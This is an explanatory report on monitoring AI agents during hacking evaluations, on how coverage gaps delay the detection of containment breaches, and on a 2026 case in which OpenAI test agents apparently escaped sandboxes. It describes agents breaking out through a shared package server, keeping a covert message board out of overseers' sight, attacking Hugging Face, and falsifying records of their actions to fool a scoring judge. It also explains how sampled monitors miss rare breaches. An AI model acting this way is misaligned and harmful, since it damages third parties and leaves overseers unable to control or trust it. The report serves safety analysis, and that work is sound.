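# Live monitoring of AI agents during testing, and how gaps between test stages delay the detection of containment breaches

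## How AI agents are tested and what can be watched while they run

Live monitoring of an AI agent means checking its reasoning, actions or network traffic while it is still working, so that a person or program can intervene before it finishes. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic put new models through thousands of agent tests before release. So do external evaluators, which are outside organisations that build or run tests of a developer's models, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Some of these tests ask the agent to hack into practice systems, because the developer wants to know what a model could do if misused before deciding how to release it.

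Every such test has a task scope, which is the set of systems the agent may touch and actions it may take. A containment breach occurs when an agent acts on systems outside that scope. The agent may have broken its isolation, found a path left open by mistake, or used access that the testers gave it on purpose. All three happened in 2026, at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI respectively, and the organisations took between days and months to notice. The delays depended partly on how good the monitors were, but probably more on which tests had a monitor at all.

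### One run, from prompt to score

The standard hacking test is the capture-the-flag task. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how it works. The model receives a fictional scenario and is told that a piece of secret information, the flag, is on another machine on the network. It must break in and retrieve the flag by any method it can find.

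One example is ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that university researchers built with help from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each task starts from a real flaw, since repaired, in software such as the Linux kernel. The agent gets a short prompt with the objective, the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026, *ExploitGym*). It must turn these into a working attack on a separate target machine, which holds the flag where no legitimate request can reach it.

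The model writes out some reasoning, called its chain of thought, and then requests an action, such as running a command or fetching a page. This request is a tool call. The model cannot run anything itself, so ordinary software around it carries out the request and returns the result. The model reasons about the result, and the cycle repeats. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a model from April 2026, averaged about 375 model calls and about 70 minutes per ExploitGym task, or one call every eleven seconds. The time limit was two hours. The transcript is the stored record of the reasoning, tool calls and results, in order.

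The commands run inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what the agent can reach. Inspect, AISI's free testing framework, keeps the model and the framework outside the sandbox and sends commands in, according to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*. AISI sorts isolation along three axes: which tools the model has, how well the sandbox protects the host machine, and what the agent can reach over the network. A sandbox can be strong on one axis and weak on another, so an agent that cannot escape onto the host machine may still have internet access.

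Tests differ in the network access they give agents. In ExploitGym, all outgoing traffic passes through a proxy, a relay server that allows connections only to a short list of approved sites, mostly for installing software packages. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Vízner and colleagues, 2026), an attacking machine connects to its target over a private network, and web search is optional.

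The settings are also easy to get wrong. When a tester supplies no configuration, Inspect generates one that disconnects the container (the packaged environment in which the commands run) from the network. But AISI's *Sandboxing*, a page of the framework's documentation, warns that a tester's own configuration replaces the generated one entirely. The underlying container software allows outgoing internet access by default, so a tester who leaves out the one line that blocks it gives the container that access. Even with the line in place, the block covers only processes inside the container. An agent whose command line has no internet access can still use a web search tool that runs outside the container.

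Scoring happens at the end of a run. In ExploitGym, the agent submits the flag, and a second AI model then reads the transcript to judge whether the agent used the intended flaw. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 of those runs counted as successes, because in the other 90 it had got in some other way. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) describes the same problem in capture-the-flag tests generally, where a memorised or looked-up flag earns the same mark as a real attack unless someone examines the trace.

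Some testers already read transcripts, or have a model read them, as part of scoring, but this is not monitoring for breaches. The ExploitGym judges assess validity after the run, and they see only the runs that produced a flag. If an agent strayed into somebody else's systems, found nothing and ran out of time, it would score zero and no judge would read its transcript.

### Why the filters are off and containment carries the load

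Developers ship their models with cyber classifiers, filters that check what goes into and comes out of a model and block prohibited hacking activity. Testers who want to measure capability usually switch them off. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 with the filters on and off. With OpenAI's default filters on, 88.2% of the attempts ended before the agent made any tool calls, and the rest never got beyond looking around, so a test with the filters on measures the filters rather than the model's capability. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the July 2026 incident that it needs to know what the underlying model can do in order to design the safeguards.

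Even with the classifiers switched off, a model's training may still lead it to refuse. Wang and colleagues counted 36 refusals by GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model. But this training offers little protection in a capture-the-flag task, where the prompt tells the agent to attack a machine and a model that follows instructions will do so. Training would have to teach the model to distinguish permitted targets from forbidden ones, often in an environment that the testers have made as realistic as they can.

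Anthropic writes that running without the usual safeguards "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026), a review of the problem, concludes that the test environment is therefore part of the security boundary and needs the same care as the rest of it. Test builders have tended to treat it as merely the setting for the benchmark.

Two features of hacking tests add to the monitoring load. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that these tests favour persistence and inventiveness in getting around obstacles, the same traits that lead an agent to probe its sandbox for ways out, and that testers run them many thousands of times. At that scale, even behaviour that occurs once in a thousand runs will appear.

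Testers may also allow outside access deliberately. AISI has given agents live internet access in some hacking tests because a capable human attacker would have it too, and AISI's *Incident Report* calls this common practice in frontier AI evaluations. With no barrier between the agent and the internet, the only limits in such a test are the prompt's instructions about scope and whatever monitoring is in place.

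### The records and the moments for a check

A test run leaves four kinds of records: the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results, the host machines' logs, and the network traffic. Who holds each record depends mostly on who operates the machine that writes it.

The team that runs the test framework holds the transcript, which consists of the first two records. For an in-house test, that team is the developer. For a test run by a partner, the partner holds the transcript first, but the developer's servers handle every call to the model, so the developer can in principle keep its own copy of what passes through them. The chain of thought is the richest of the four records, since it often contains the agent's stated reason for an action before the agent takes it. It is still incomplete, and Anthropic cautions in its later assessment of its own incidents that models do not always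 put into words everything that bears on their decisions. Tool calls are a more reliable record of what the agent asked for, but a command that starts another program may set off many actions that never appear in the transcript.

Host logs record which processes started, who gained which privileges, and which files changed. Network logs show which outside addresses a machine contacted and how much data moved, but seldom the content, because most web traffic is encrypted. A security or infrastructure team usually holds both kinds of log and may know little about the test that produced them. If the security team sees a burst of scanning during a hacking test, it may assume the test is working as designed. The evaluation team knows what the agent was supposed to attack but may never look at a network log.

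These records can be checked before an action, during the run or after it. The strictest check is a blocking monitor, which examines a tool call before it is carried out and can stop it. Inspect has a simple version, described in AISI's *Tool Approval*, in which a human approves each call, rejects it or terminates the run. No one could do this for a whole benchmark, since one pass through ExploitGym takes about 337,000 calls to the model at GPT-5.5's average. At that scale, another program has to do the blocking, either a set of rules or a second AI model, and it must decide quickly from the evidence so far.

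Other live monitors follow the run without delaying it. They can alert a human or end the run, but only after the action that triggered them has happened. That may be good enough for a network scan, but it isn't for an upload of private data.

Review after a run can draw on the whole transcript, and it can be slow and thorough. It can also cover a very large number of runs. In 2026, one Anthropic search covered about 481 million transcripts, and a crude first pass selected 9.2 million of them for a model to read. But review after a run cannot stop anything the agent does during it. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so even a reviewer who opened the transcript as soon as the agent finished could have been more than a day late.

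The monitor needs a description of the task scope whenever it runs. An attempt to break into a machine would justify an alarm in most software, but it is the assignment in a capture-the-flag task, where an attack on the practice target may look identical to an attack on a stranger's server except for the address. The scope therefore has to be set in the prompt, the network settings and the monitor's instructions, and someone has to make sure that all three agree.

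### Test stages and the gaps between them

A model runs in several distinct settings before the public sees it. The main test stages are these:

- training, above all reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts huge numbers of tasks and a reward for success shapes its later behaviour;
- in-house evaluation, in which the developer tests the model on its own machines;
- partner-run evaluation, in which an external evaluator supplies the tasks, the machines or both;
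- internal use, in which the developer's staff put the model to work on coding and research.

Training, testing and internal use overlap. A developer may test a half-trained model on Monday, let some of its engineers use it on Tuesday and keep training it all week.

Engineers attach a monitor to a particular system, such as the coding tool that staff use or the cluster on which training runs, rather than to a model. The same model can therefore be closely monitored in one system and not monitored at all in another. Coverage is the share of runs or test stages that a monitor checks, and it is separate from how well the monitor works on the runs it covers.

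Monitoring coverage was usually uneven before the summer of 2026. OpenAI had monitored chains of thought for some time but, according to its report, had focused on internal coding and paid less attention to research workloads such as training and evaluation. Anthropic described its own gap: "What this work missed was evaluations—and third-party evaluations above all."

Monitoring differs between stages partly because of where people expected trouble. Staff who use a coding agent give it access to valuable internal systems, while a practice network of fictional companies appears to contain nothing worth protecting. There are also technical obstacles to reusing one stage's monitor in another. In training, a monitor that affects the reward can teach the model to hide the behaviour instead of avoiding it, so Anthropic had to modify its evaluation monitor before using it on training runs. In a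 partner's test, the sandbox and network belong to another company, so the developer needs permission to install a sensor there, and each side can easily assume that the other is watching.

### Detection delay

Detection delay is the time from a breach to the moment someone able to stop it understands what happened. The delay can be split into four parts, each with its own causes.

First, some system has to record a signal. If nobody logs outgoing connections, for example, the later steps can't begin. Next, a person or program has to check the record against a rule for what counts as suspicious and raise an alert. Someone then has to interpret the alert correctly. Finally, someone with authority has to act by pausing the run or cutting off its network. A better classifier shortens only the second step. The delay can continue even when an alert fires on time, as it did at OpenAI in June 2026,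 when on-call staff looked into an alert and advised that the evaluation need not stop. Siddik's suggested protocol for hacking tests therefore has testers decide beforehand who may pause a run, who is told about a problem and who notifies outsiders. It also has them list and test every route out of the sandbox.

In partner-run tests, different organisations may handle the four parts. The partner's firewall holds the signal, the developer's staff are best able to interpret the model's behaviour, and either organisation may have to phone the other to get the machines switched off.

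How much coverage matters, compared with the quality of the monitor, is easiest to see in a formula. For breaches spread over several test stages,

mean delay = Σ p · [c · r · d_live + (1 − c · r) · d_review]

where the sum runs over the stages. For each stage, p is its share of all breaches, c is the coverage (here the share of the stage's runs that the monitor sees) and r is the catch rate, the share of breaches in those runs that the monitor detects. The product c · r is then the chance that live monitoring catches a given breach. If it does, the delay is d_live. If it does not, the breach waits for after-the-fact review and the delay is d_review.

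In an invented example, 30% of breaches happen in training, 40% in in-house tests and 30% in partner tests. Only the in-house tests have a live monitor, which covers 90% of the runs and catches 90% of the breaches in them. Review finds all other breaches after 60 days, and the delay in live detection is small enough to ignore. For in-house tests, c · r is 0.81, so 19% of the breaches are found only in review, and the stage adds 0.4 × 0.19 × 60, or about 4.6 days, to the mean detection delay. Each of the two unmonitored stages adds 0.3 × 60, or 18 days. The table compares this case with two possible improvements.

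| Contribution to mean delay, in days | Monitor on in-house tests only | Same coverage, perfect catch rate | Original monitor, extended to partner tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 18.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| In-house tests | 4.6 | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| Partner tests | 18.0 | 18.0 | 3.4 |
| Mean delay | about 41 | about 38 | about 26 |

Perfecting the monitor shortens the mean detection delay by about two days, while also using the imperfect monitor in a second stage shortens it by almost fifteen. Improving only the in-house tests cannot bring the mean below 36 days, because the other two stages together contribute that much.

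In the first column, about 32% of breaches end almost at once and the other 68% run for the full two months, so none lasts the mean of 41 days. The delay d_live also includes human delays, such as the time staff take to understand an alert. If they took five days to understand each live alert, the mean in the first column would rise by only 1.6 days, but an agent could do serious harm to a stranger's servers in those five days. If nobody has planned a review, d_review has no upper limit.

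The least certain input is p, the share of breaches that occur in each stage. A developer can estimate p only from the breaches it has found, which are mostly in the stages it monitors or reviews. A stage with no monitor and no regular review will show few breaches or none, so the estimate will make it look like the last place to spend money on monitoring.

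## How tests were monitored before July 2026

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI put most of their monitoring effort into released products and the coding agents their own staff used. Capability tests seemed less dangerous. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that a practice range containing only fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk", but it had by then concluded that a capable agent is a threat in itself, even in an environment with no sensitive information.

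The older view also shaped formal risk assessments. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) assesses the risk that Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model, abuses its access inside an organisation to tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions. Anthropic examined six ways this could happen, such as planting flaws in code or poisoning the training data of later models, and all six concerned use of the model within Anthropic. None of them closely matches the case of an agent that attacks a third party's server from a partner's test machine.

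### What Anthropic monitored

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed automatic monitoring of Claude Code, its coding agent. By April the company was monitoring most agent use by staff. The monitoring was done offline, after the agent had acted. One monitor, a Claude model, read the agents' output, including their reasoning. It covered all output from the most common agent programs and 5% of other output that showed signs of tool use. Another monitor also read the prompts, in a 25% sample of exchanges where the common programs took an action. A filter then discarded about 95% of that monitor's flags, and researchers read roughly 50 runs a week themselves.

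This system did not cover reinforcement learning or most evaluations, as Anthropic said publicly in April. Training had its own monitors, which looked for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended) and other unwanted behavior. By spring, however, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic kept the transcripts of most evaluations and could investigate later if it had a reason to.

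That spring, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, and expanded the monitoring of its host machines. These measures protected Anthropic's own systems, but the company later admitted that they had not covered evaluations. In August, Anthropic said it had watched some high-risk tests live but had generally only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterward.

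Anthropic had described the gap in print four months earlier, so "missed" is not quite the right word. It knew that its monitors did not cover most tests, but it seems not to have regarded this as a danger to anyone outside. It relied largely on the configuration of the test environment for containment. If someone misconfigured the environment, there was often no other barrier, and nobody was watching live.

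### What OpenAI built instead

OpenAI also relied heavily on isolation, but with a more elaborate setup. Each training or evaluation run got its own container, according to OpenAI's technical report. Inside it, the agent had a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install software. OpenAI set the network rules separately from the container and varied them by workload. Some runs were supposed to have no internet access or no tools, while others needed limited browsing or software packages.

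Agents fetched packages from an internal copy rather than from the public registries. The copy was served by Artifactory, a third-party product that OpenAI hosted in its research environment. Some workloads could also get web pages through WebCache, a separate service that provided internet content under central controls. OpenAI wanted to prevent uncontrolled outgoing traffic and to be able to trace network activity to individual models. It describes the rules as a balance between security and usefulness, based on its understanding of the threat at the time.

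The containers were isolated from one another, but many of them used the same package service. Separate runs can leave traces for each other on a shared service like this. It also has more privileges than the containers, so an agent that takes it over may gain a route to the internet that its own container lacks. The design therefore depended on the package service being at least as hard to break into as the containers, and OpenAI was using that service in tests of agents that look for software flaws.

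OpenAI had security tools in the research environment that could raise alerts about unusual network or account activity. It mostly lacked monitoring of the agents' reasoning there, because it had concentrated that effort on internal coding. After the incident, OpenAI set out to create a common monitoring baseline for accounts, networks and control systems across its research environments, which suggests that coverage had been uneven.

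### What a sample of transcripts can find

How much protection did Anthropic's sampling offer? Suppose that a reviewer reads a random share q of the runs, and that k of all the runs contain a breach. Each of these bad runs stays out of the sample with probability 1 − q, so all k stay out with probability (1 − q)^k. The chance that the sample includes at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^k

If the reviewer reads 5% of all runs (q = 5%), the chance that the sample includes a bad run is 5% when there is one bad run and about 19% when there are four. One of the incidents that Anthropic found in July 2026 consisted of four runs of the same test, so four is a realistic number. At q = 5%, the sample is more likely than not to include a bad run only if there are at least 14. To have a 95% chance of including at least one of four bad runs, the reviewer would have to read about 53% of all runs.

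Anthropic has not published the share of evaluation transcripts that it sampled, so the 5% here is only an illustration.

If the reviewer catches a fraction r of the bad runs they read, q · r replaces q. With r at 80%, the 19% chance of catching at least one of four bad runs falls to about 15%. If the reviewer samples whole tests instead of single runs, four bad runs of the same test are either all in the sample or all out of it, so the chance of seeing any of them is back to 5%.

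Sampling still works well for the questions that evaluation teams usually ask, such as how often a model cheats. If a model cheats in 1% of 100,000 runs, a 5% sample will contain about 50 examples, which is enough to study. But if it breaks into a third party's server in four of those runs, the same sample will probably contain none of them.

The monitor also covered far more than 25% of staff coding, because Anthropic sampled individual exchanges there rather than whole runs, and an agent's later prompts usually contain a record of its earlier steps. If those steps stay in the prompt and every exchange is eligible for sampling, a bad action followed by nine more exchanges has about a 94% chance (1 − 0.75^10) of appearing in at least one sampled exchange. Anthropic accordingly said that the monitor covered the majority of prompts from the most common agent programs.

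### Warnings already in print

The broadest warning came in May 2026 from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems' abilities and risks. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to confidential information about how the companies used and monitored them. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

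The incidents in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) came from published documents such as system cards (reports that developers issue with new models), private reports from the companies, and cheating in METR's own tests. METR rated each incident for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its permitted bounds, and for deceptiveness. Overreach included breaking out of sandboxes and using exploits to reach the internet, while deceptive behaviour included lying to users and erasing evidence.

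The 44 incidents are not 44 escapes, and they can't be used to calculate a rate because nobody counted the runs in which nothing went wrong. They also include only the incidents that somebody noticed. Still, METR concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely overreached or deceived to finish the task or appear to. Hacking tests consist largely of hard tasks, so this finding should have worried anyone who ran them without a live monitor.

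According to METR, the monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied and an agent could disable or fool them. David Rein, a METR researcher who worked inside Anthropic to test its monitoring of agents, found cloud jobs that were not monitored at all, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). Some gaps of this kind remained after the spring. A blog post on a later Anthropic document, *Anthropic's August 2026 risk report* (2026), notes that offline monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

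Anthropic published results from the METR exercise in April. Of ten attack strategies that a person devised with moderate effort, about seven and a half largely failed against the version of the monitor then in use (the half presumably reflects a mixed result). The best human strategy got past it almost every time. METR did not think models of the time could do the same, because monitors able to read notes like the researcher's would have caught a model almost immediately.

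Anthropic's April document warned that test sandboxes were sometimes misconfigured in ways that could let an agent as capable as Mythos Preview escape. It also mentioned dangerous actions that the model had taken during internal use, which are described in its system card. The offline monitors had surfaced several of the most important ones. In two other cases, Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The monitor flagged both, but the system passed neither on to a researcher, probably because later filtering focused on the risks that Anthropic had ranked highest.

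These cases came from the part of Anthropic's work that its monitors covered best. Anthropic cautioned that the monitors might not reliably catch rare incidents of this kind in training, and most evaluations had even less coverage. METR was mainly studying a different question, whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running inside a company without human knowledge or permission.

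### The case for the old practice

Some of the reasons for running tests this way were good. One reason was the number of runs. Anthropic began its hacking tests in February 2025 with 40 challenges. By July 2026 it had to review 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model might have reached the internet. Researchers were reading flagged staff runs at a rate of 50 a week, and at that rate, reading all the evaluation runs would have taken about 54 years.

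Automated monitors could handle the volume, but the existing ones were poorly suited to these tests. OpenAI reports that its product safeguards would have flagged its models' output in ExploitGym, the benchmark in use during its July incident, as unsafe. Such filters would also flag runs that stayed within scope. To tell the two apart, someone would have had to build a monitor for the scope of each test, at a stage when few people expected trouble.

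Testers were also short of time and money. Some told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that they had only days to study a model before release, down from weeks. Researchers often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage limits. Using a second model to read every step adds to the cost of testing. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, noted that outside testers also depended on developers' goodwill for access, which may have made it harder to ask for more time. Some testers had also decided that more realistic tests justified wider network access. AISI, for example, gave agents open internet access.

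Developers could also argue that the models were too weak to do much harm. In April, Anthropic said that the errors it had found in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes did not pose significant safety risks "for a model at this capability level", but that more capable models would need more rigour. METR's findings partly supported the argument that the models were too weak. Agents were much worse at stealth and strategic judgement than at engineering, and they could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation.

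The argument that an agent is too weak to escape holds only if the sandbox is sound, because even an unskilled agent can use a connection that someone has left open.

The most careful argument for reviewing runs afterwards was that a model prone to misbehave would probably do so more than once, giving the monitors another chance to catch it each time. Suppose that a model has n good opportunities to misbehave and takes each with probability p. Exactly one attempt is most likely when p = 1/n, where its probability is (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which falls towards 37% as n grows. For large n, the model then has about a 37% chance of never trying and a 26% chance of trying at least twice. If it does try once, the chance that it tries again is therefore only about 42% at this value of p, though it is higher for a model that misbehaves more freely.

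Repeats also help much less when the monitor checks few of the runs. With a 5% sample, there is about a 10% chance that a reviewer sees at least one of two breaches. Anthropic made the argument about harms that it could undo once it found them, such as bad code in its own systems. For actions that nobody can reverse, it called after-the-fact monitoring "an unsuitable mitigation". Copying private data from another company's server cannot be reversed, and the developer may not know which company to warn until someone reads the transcript.

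## OpenAI, May to July 2026: warnings from training that did not stop the evaluation

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym got out of their sandboxes, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 19 July, about eight days after the agents began taking secrets from Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI's security staff realised that something was wrong. Other staff had already seen much of the same behaviour around 26 May and again on 27 June. In early July, a response team had rebuilt a server that the agents had taken over, and the tests started again the next day. Most of the dates and times (in UTC) come from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August.

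### A message board grows out of training

The behaviour began in training, on tasks that the agents had no legitimate way to finish. On 8 May, an agent got a spreadsheet task that relied on files in Google Drive, but its sandbox had no internet access. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. The agent kept trying, and attempted to reach the internet through Artifactory, the shared service from which agents installed software packages. The attempt failed but left a file on the service.

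On 12 May, another agent needed a missing protein database file and left a note on Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post that accompanied the report, quotes the agent's chain of thought, in which it judged that the idea would probably not work. But by the next day other agents had found such notes and were adding their own. They could do this without breaking into anything because OpenAI had given them all the same login. OpenAI has since traced the files in its records, but it reports no alert from these first days.

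Such a board undermines testers' assumption that runs are independent. If each of 1,200 agents working alone has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way out of its sandbox, there is a 70% chance (1 − 0.999^1200) that at least one finds a way, and on average about one gets out. If the agents share what they find, all the others can copy the first one that succeeds.

On 26 May, agents got onto the internet through Artifactory for the first time, helped by information on the board. The same day, agents in another research workload, which had web access through a different service, found six publicly exposed Hugging Face user tokens and used them to create a repository and a relay on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this incident with the July break-in, but it was a similar misuse of Hugging Face's service 46 days earlier.

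Around that date, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw instances of internet access that the rules did not allow. OpenAI has not said which team this was, whom the team told, or whether the team tried to stop anything.

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists the events that OpenAI described at the Black Hat security conference in August. According to this timeline, OpenAI began training a new and "highly persistent" experimental model on 11 June. The model, which OpenAI calls Internal Model 1 (IM1), could read the messages that earlier models had left, and it later led the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI could have closed the board in the 16 days between the team's observation and the start of IM1's training. IM1 would then have started without an example to follow, although it might still have invented a board of its own,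 as earlier models had.

The training transcripts also showed a more gradual warning sign, which OpenAI measured only after the incident. Over one of the training runs that contributed to IM1, agents increasingly probed the systems around them. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. Training sometimes rewarded these shortcuts, making them more likely to recur.

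According to the blog post, OpenAI was already running reasoning monitors on many of its main training runs at the time. The post does not state whether the monitors covered these runs. Even if they did, they may not have been set up to detect this behaviour. For the later review, OpenAI adjusted its monitors to catch more of the behaviour it by then knew about.

### The alert of 27 June

By late June, agents taking the ExploitGym evaluation were using the same service, Artifactory, as agents in training. On 26 June some of them obtained administrator rights over it. The next day a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a scan that looks for ways into other machines on a network. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory to leave each other messages and to reach the rest of the network. The on-call staff then advised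 that the run could continue.

OpenAI has not given the responders' reasons. They may have thought scanning was normal in a hacking test, and the activity they had traced was inside OpenAI's research environment. But in ExploitGym, an agent's task is to attack one assigned target. Coordinating with other agents through a package server is not part of that task, so once the responders had found agents doing this, they had good grounds to treat the run as out of scope.

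The late May observation that agents had reached the internet through Artifactory would have made the case for stopping much stronger. Anyone who knew about it would have seen a possible breach in progress, rather than what might have looked like only an odd form of cheating. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the on-call staff had been told. They also seem to have missed that the agents now controlled the server, because OpenAI says it discovered this on 5 July.

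Staff elsewhere in the company may have known of another warning. Nolan (2026) reported that a swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year, that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, and that unnamed employees had known for weeks. Willison dates the first posts to 24 May, followed by about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. The edits stopped on 22 June, from which he infers that OpenAI had shut the agents down. If he is right, someone at OpenAI knew that agents were interfering with an outside website five days before the on-call staff decided to let the ExploitGym run continue.

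### The repair of 5 July

Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory and took it down. Monitoring raised an alert on 5 July, and during the recovery responders found an unauthorised user account and unauthorised repositories, along with added software that could run commands. They opened a security incident at 19:50. The agents had held administrator rights for about nine days. Responders found the breach because the agents had caused an outage that engineers were bound to notice.

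OpenAI responded quickly by ordinary security standards. It took the server offline the same day, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running by 01:16 on 6 July, less than six hours after the incident opened. OpenAI removed the shared login from new research workloads, blocked the known vulnerable routes and reported the flaw to Artifactory's developer, JFrog. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the company believed it had fixed the problem. OpenAI resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July.

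These measures addressed how the agents had taken over the server, but not why they had tried or what the model had learned. IM1 had trained while the board and the unintended internet access existed, and wiping the server would not remove any habits it had learned during that training.

The tasks had not changed either. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), and some of these may have no solution. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the attack, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning allowances were also more likely to join the board, and OpenAI had given some agents far more than its products allow. OpenAI could have removed the unsolved tasks or reduced the reasoning allowance before restarting the evaluation, but either change would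 have made the test a poorer measure of the models' limits.

In Willison's account of the Black Hat talk, OpenAI deleted the board's messages as part of the repair, which makes it sound as though the response team knew about the board and deleted them deliberately. OpenAI's blog post three weeks later described the deletion as a side effect of the rebuild. Its technical report adds that neither the board's existence nor the significance of the communication was apparent to the leaders responsible for detection and response. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, also wrote on X in August that the company had not been aware of the agents' covert communications at that point.

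The two versions imply different failures. If the leaders knew about the board and restarted the tests anyway, they accepted a risk they understood. If they did not know, the company had failed to tell them what its on-call staff had found eight days earlier. The later, more detailed account supports the second explanation, but it comes only from OpenAI. OpenAI probably had access to the messages, since it had preserved the old server's storage.

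One more clue came at 12:56 on 6 July, when the rebuilt server returned errors to three requests for outside addresses. Cyber evaluations were still paused, so the requests presumably came from other research work. The repair had blocked them, but some agents were evidently still trying to get out.

### The board returns

Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt server came online. At 16:01 they began leaving messages on the server by a new method. Later that day one agent, stuck on an impossible task, started what became the main board.

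METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR staff and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research, reports that within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined the main board and sent over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, an average of over 500 an hour. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

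These were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, but a random sample of one run in 400 would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one agent that was using the board. The runs were very long, so a second model would have had to do most of the reading, and it would have had to start before the runs ended to help in time.

The signals grew stronger over the next three days. On 9 July an agent gained full control of the virtual machine that hosted its sandbox and tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, but the agent then got around them through Artifactory. OpenAI mentions no alert about the blocked connection. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the board.

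The agents obtained the first secrets from a Hugging Face production server at 04:38 on 11 July, and ran their own commands on a production server at 16:07. In under 13 hours they went from running code in one server process to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together). By 13 July they had run code on 41 production workers, taken full control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also collected credentials for Hugging Face's databases, cloud accounts and internal messaging, along with a limited amount of private data.

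METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test would score them. Within hours of the board's creation, they had found a way to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a judge to check how they had obtained the flag. They therefore spent most of their effort on deceiving that judge, including by falsifying records of their own actions. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

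Many agents wrote that they were exceeding the task scope. One noted that it was attacking Hugging Face with a leaked token, "potentially outside intended scope", and others refused to take part because the activity was plainly wrong. These explicit statements would have been available to a live monitor reading the chains of thought, but OpenAI's reasoning monitors were not running on these evaluations, so its staff read the statements only afterwards.

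### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that autonomous AI agents had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data had been affected. Some OpenAI staff had seen agents built on earlier models reach the internet in May, but the company apparently did not yet suspect that its own agents were the attackers.

The alert that led staff to stop the runs came at 12:03 on 19 July. It concerned unusual use of accounts associated with Artifactory, because by then the agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems. Staff correctly linked the alert to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the security tool that had raised the alert. They also gained full control of one of the machines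 hosting Artifactory.

OpenAI discovered the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July, almost by chance. Its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them while responding to the attack, and that the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server had appeared in its investigation.

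In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This is true of the attack on OpenAI's own systems, but the published record does not show that any OpenAI monitor detected the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI connected the two attacks only by talking to Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of its role only when Hugging Face followed up the server name.

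OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with IM1's family of models by 23 July, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version of the model.

### Where the 54 days went

For each warning, the table shows which step of the response failed (recording the signal, raising an alert, interpreting it or acting on it) and how long before the 19 July alert the warning came.

| Warning | Who knew | What they did | Days to 19 July | Where the response failed |
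|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May: first note to other agents | Nobody, as far as OpenAI reports | Nothing | 68 | No alert |
| 26 May: board use and forbidden internet access | An internal team | Not disclosed | 54 | Interpretation and hand-over |
| 27 June: port sweep | On-call staff | Traced it to ExploitGym and let the run continue | 22 | Interpretation and hand-over |
| 5 July: takeover of Artifactory | Response team and its leaders | Rebuilt the server and resumed tests | 14 | Interpretation |
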